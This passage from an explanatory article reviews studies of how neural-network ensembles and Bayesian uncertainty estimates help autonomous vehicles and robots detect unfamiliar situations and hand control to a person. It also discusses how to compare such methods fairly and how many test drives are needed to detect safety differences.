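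Lütjens and colleagues also trained the robot with pedestrians who helped to avoid it and tested it with pedestrians who didn't. The networks' uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that the behaviour may not have been new to the networks, because cooperative pedestrians also walk straight ahead when far from the robot, or that dropout was overconfident. In either case, a system that measures only position and speed can fail to recognise that a pedestrian is dangerous.

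### Unfamiliar roads and weather

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained driving networks in one simulated town and tested them on roundabouts, hills and odd-angled turns that the town didn't contain. Each network in an ensemble scores a possible path by how likely an expert driver would be to take it. The car picks the path with the highest average log score, or the path whose lowest score is highest.

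Suppose three networks give plan A scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, and all give plan B 0.3. Plan A has the higher plain average, at 0.6 against 0.3. Plan B ranks higher if the logarithms of the scores are averaged, which is equivalent to comparing geometric means of 0.09 for A and 0.3 for B. Plan B also ranks higher if plans are compared by their lowest score. Under either of the last two rules, a very low score from one network can be enough to reject a plan.

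| Share of drives completed without an infraction | Odd-angled turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average of logarithms | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The second row is a control. It uses the same kind of ensemble but follows the most optimistic network, and on roundabouts it did worse than a single network. The improvement therefore came from how the car used the disagreement between networks. The car still failed on more than half of the roundabout drives, and each column is based on only 40 to 70 drives per method. Filos and colleagues also found that the ensemble's disagreement four seconds before a crash was a useful warning, so a car could request help when no plan looked safe.

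In an earlier CARLA study, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues trained a convolutional network to steer around a roundabout in clear midday conditions, then tested it in different weather. Only the network's later layers were Bayesian. Across all the weather conditions tested, the car stayed within its safe boundaries in 91% of runs with variational inference, 77% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 58% with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in clear weather, and it scored 87% across the conditions without rain.

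The wide spread in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's predictions made it useful as a warning, but also caused more of its drives to leave the boundaries. The test measured steering without a stopping rule and included no standard network for comparison.

In a separate test, the car approached a stationary vehicle from 40 metres away. It slowed down when mutual information was high or when fewer than 70% of the sampled networks predicted a steering angle close to the chosen one. When fewer than 60% did, it braked and signalled for a person to take over. In unfamiliar conditions, the rule raised the share of safe runs from 0% to 90%. On the familiar road, the car stayed safe and never signalled for help, so the rule did not stop it everywhere. But the team had set the thresholds after watching uncertainty rise as the car approached that obstacle, and another obstacle might need different ones.

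### Comparing methods fairly

Cautious systems should be compared at the same stopping rate. In McAllister and colleagues' results, the standard network averts 85.3% of crashes at 50% autonomy, and the bootstrap ensemble averts 65.2% at 90%. The ensemble does better at every level of autonomy reported for both, but someone who saw only those two figures would prefer the standard network.

Differences in computation can also distort a comparison. The uncertainty-aware methods in that study drew 100 samples for each image, while a standard network needs one pass. An engineer could use the same computation to run a larger standard network or a higher frame rate. Other studies kept the networks the same and changed only whether the vehicle used the disagreement between them.

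| Study | Main comparison | Similar computation? | How it measured the cost of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllister and colleagues | Several predictions against a single network | No | Time under human control |
| Kahn and colleagues | Same networks, uncertainty ignored | Yes | Speed and progress |
| Lütjens and colleagues | Same networks, disagreement ignored | Yes | Time to reach the goal |
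| Filos and colleagues | Same kind of ensemble, optimistic choice | Yes | Only completed drives counted as successes |
| Michelmore and colleagues | Same network, no stopping rule | Yes | Requests for help on a familiar road |

Comparing methods that use similar amounts of computation shows whether disagreement between networks is useful if an engineer has already decided to run several. It doesn't show whether running several networks is a better use of resources than running one large network or adding a second sensor.

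The number of drives limits how small a difference in safety a test can detect. If a fallback halves the crash rate from 1% of drives to 0.5%, an engineer needs about 4,700 independent drives with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Tao and colleagues had 108 drives for each kind of damage, enough to detect only large effects. Michelmore and colleagues give a formula for the number of simulated runs needed to estimate a safety probability. At 95% confidence, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes 738 runs, and estimating it to within 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million.

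Testing in deliberately dangerous scenes takes fewer drives because crashes are common in them, but it doesn't show how often the vehicle stops needlessly. Measuring that requires a separate test on ordinary drives with working sensors. If the vehicle makes no needless stops in 300 such drives, an engineer can be 95% confident that it would stop needlessly in fewer than about 1% of ordinary drives.
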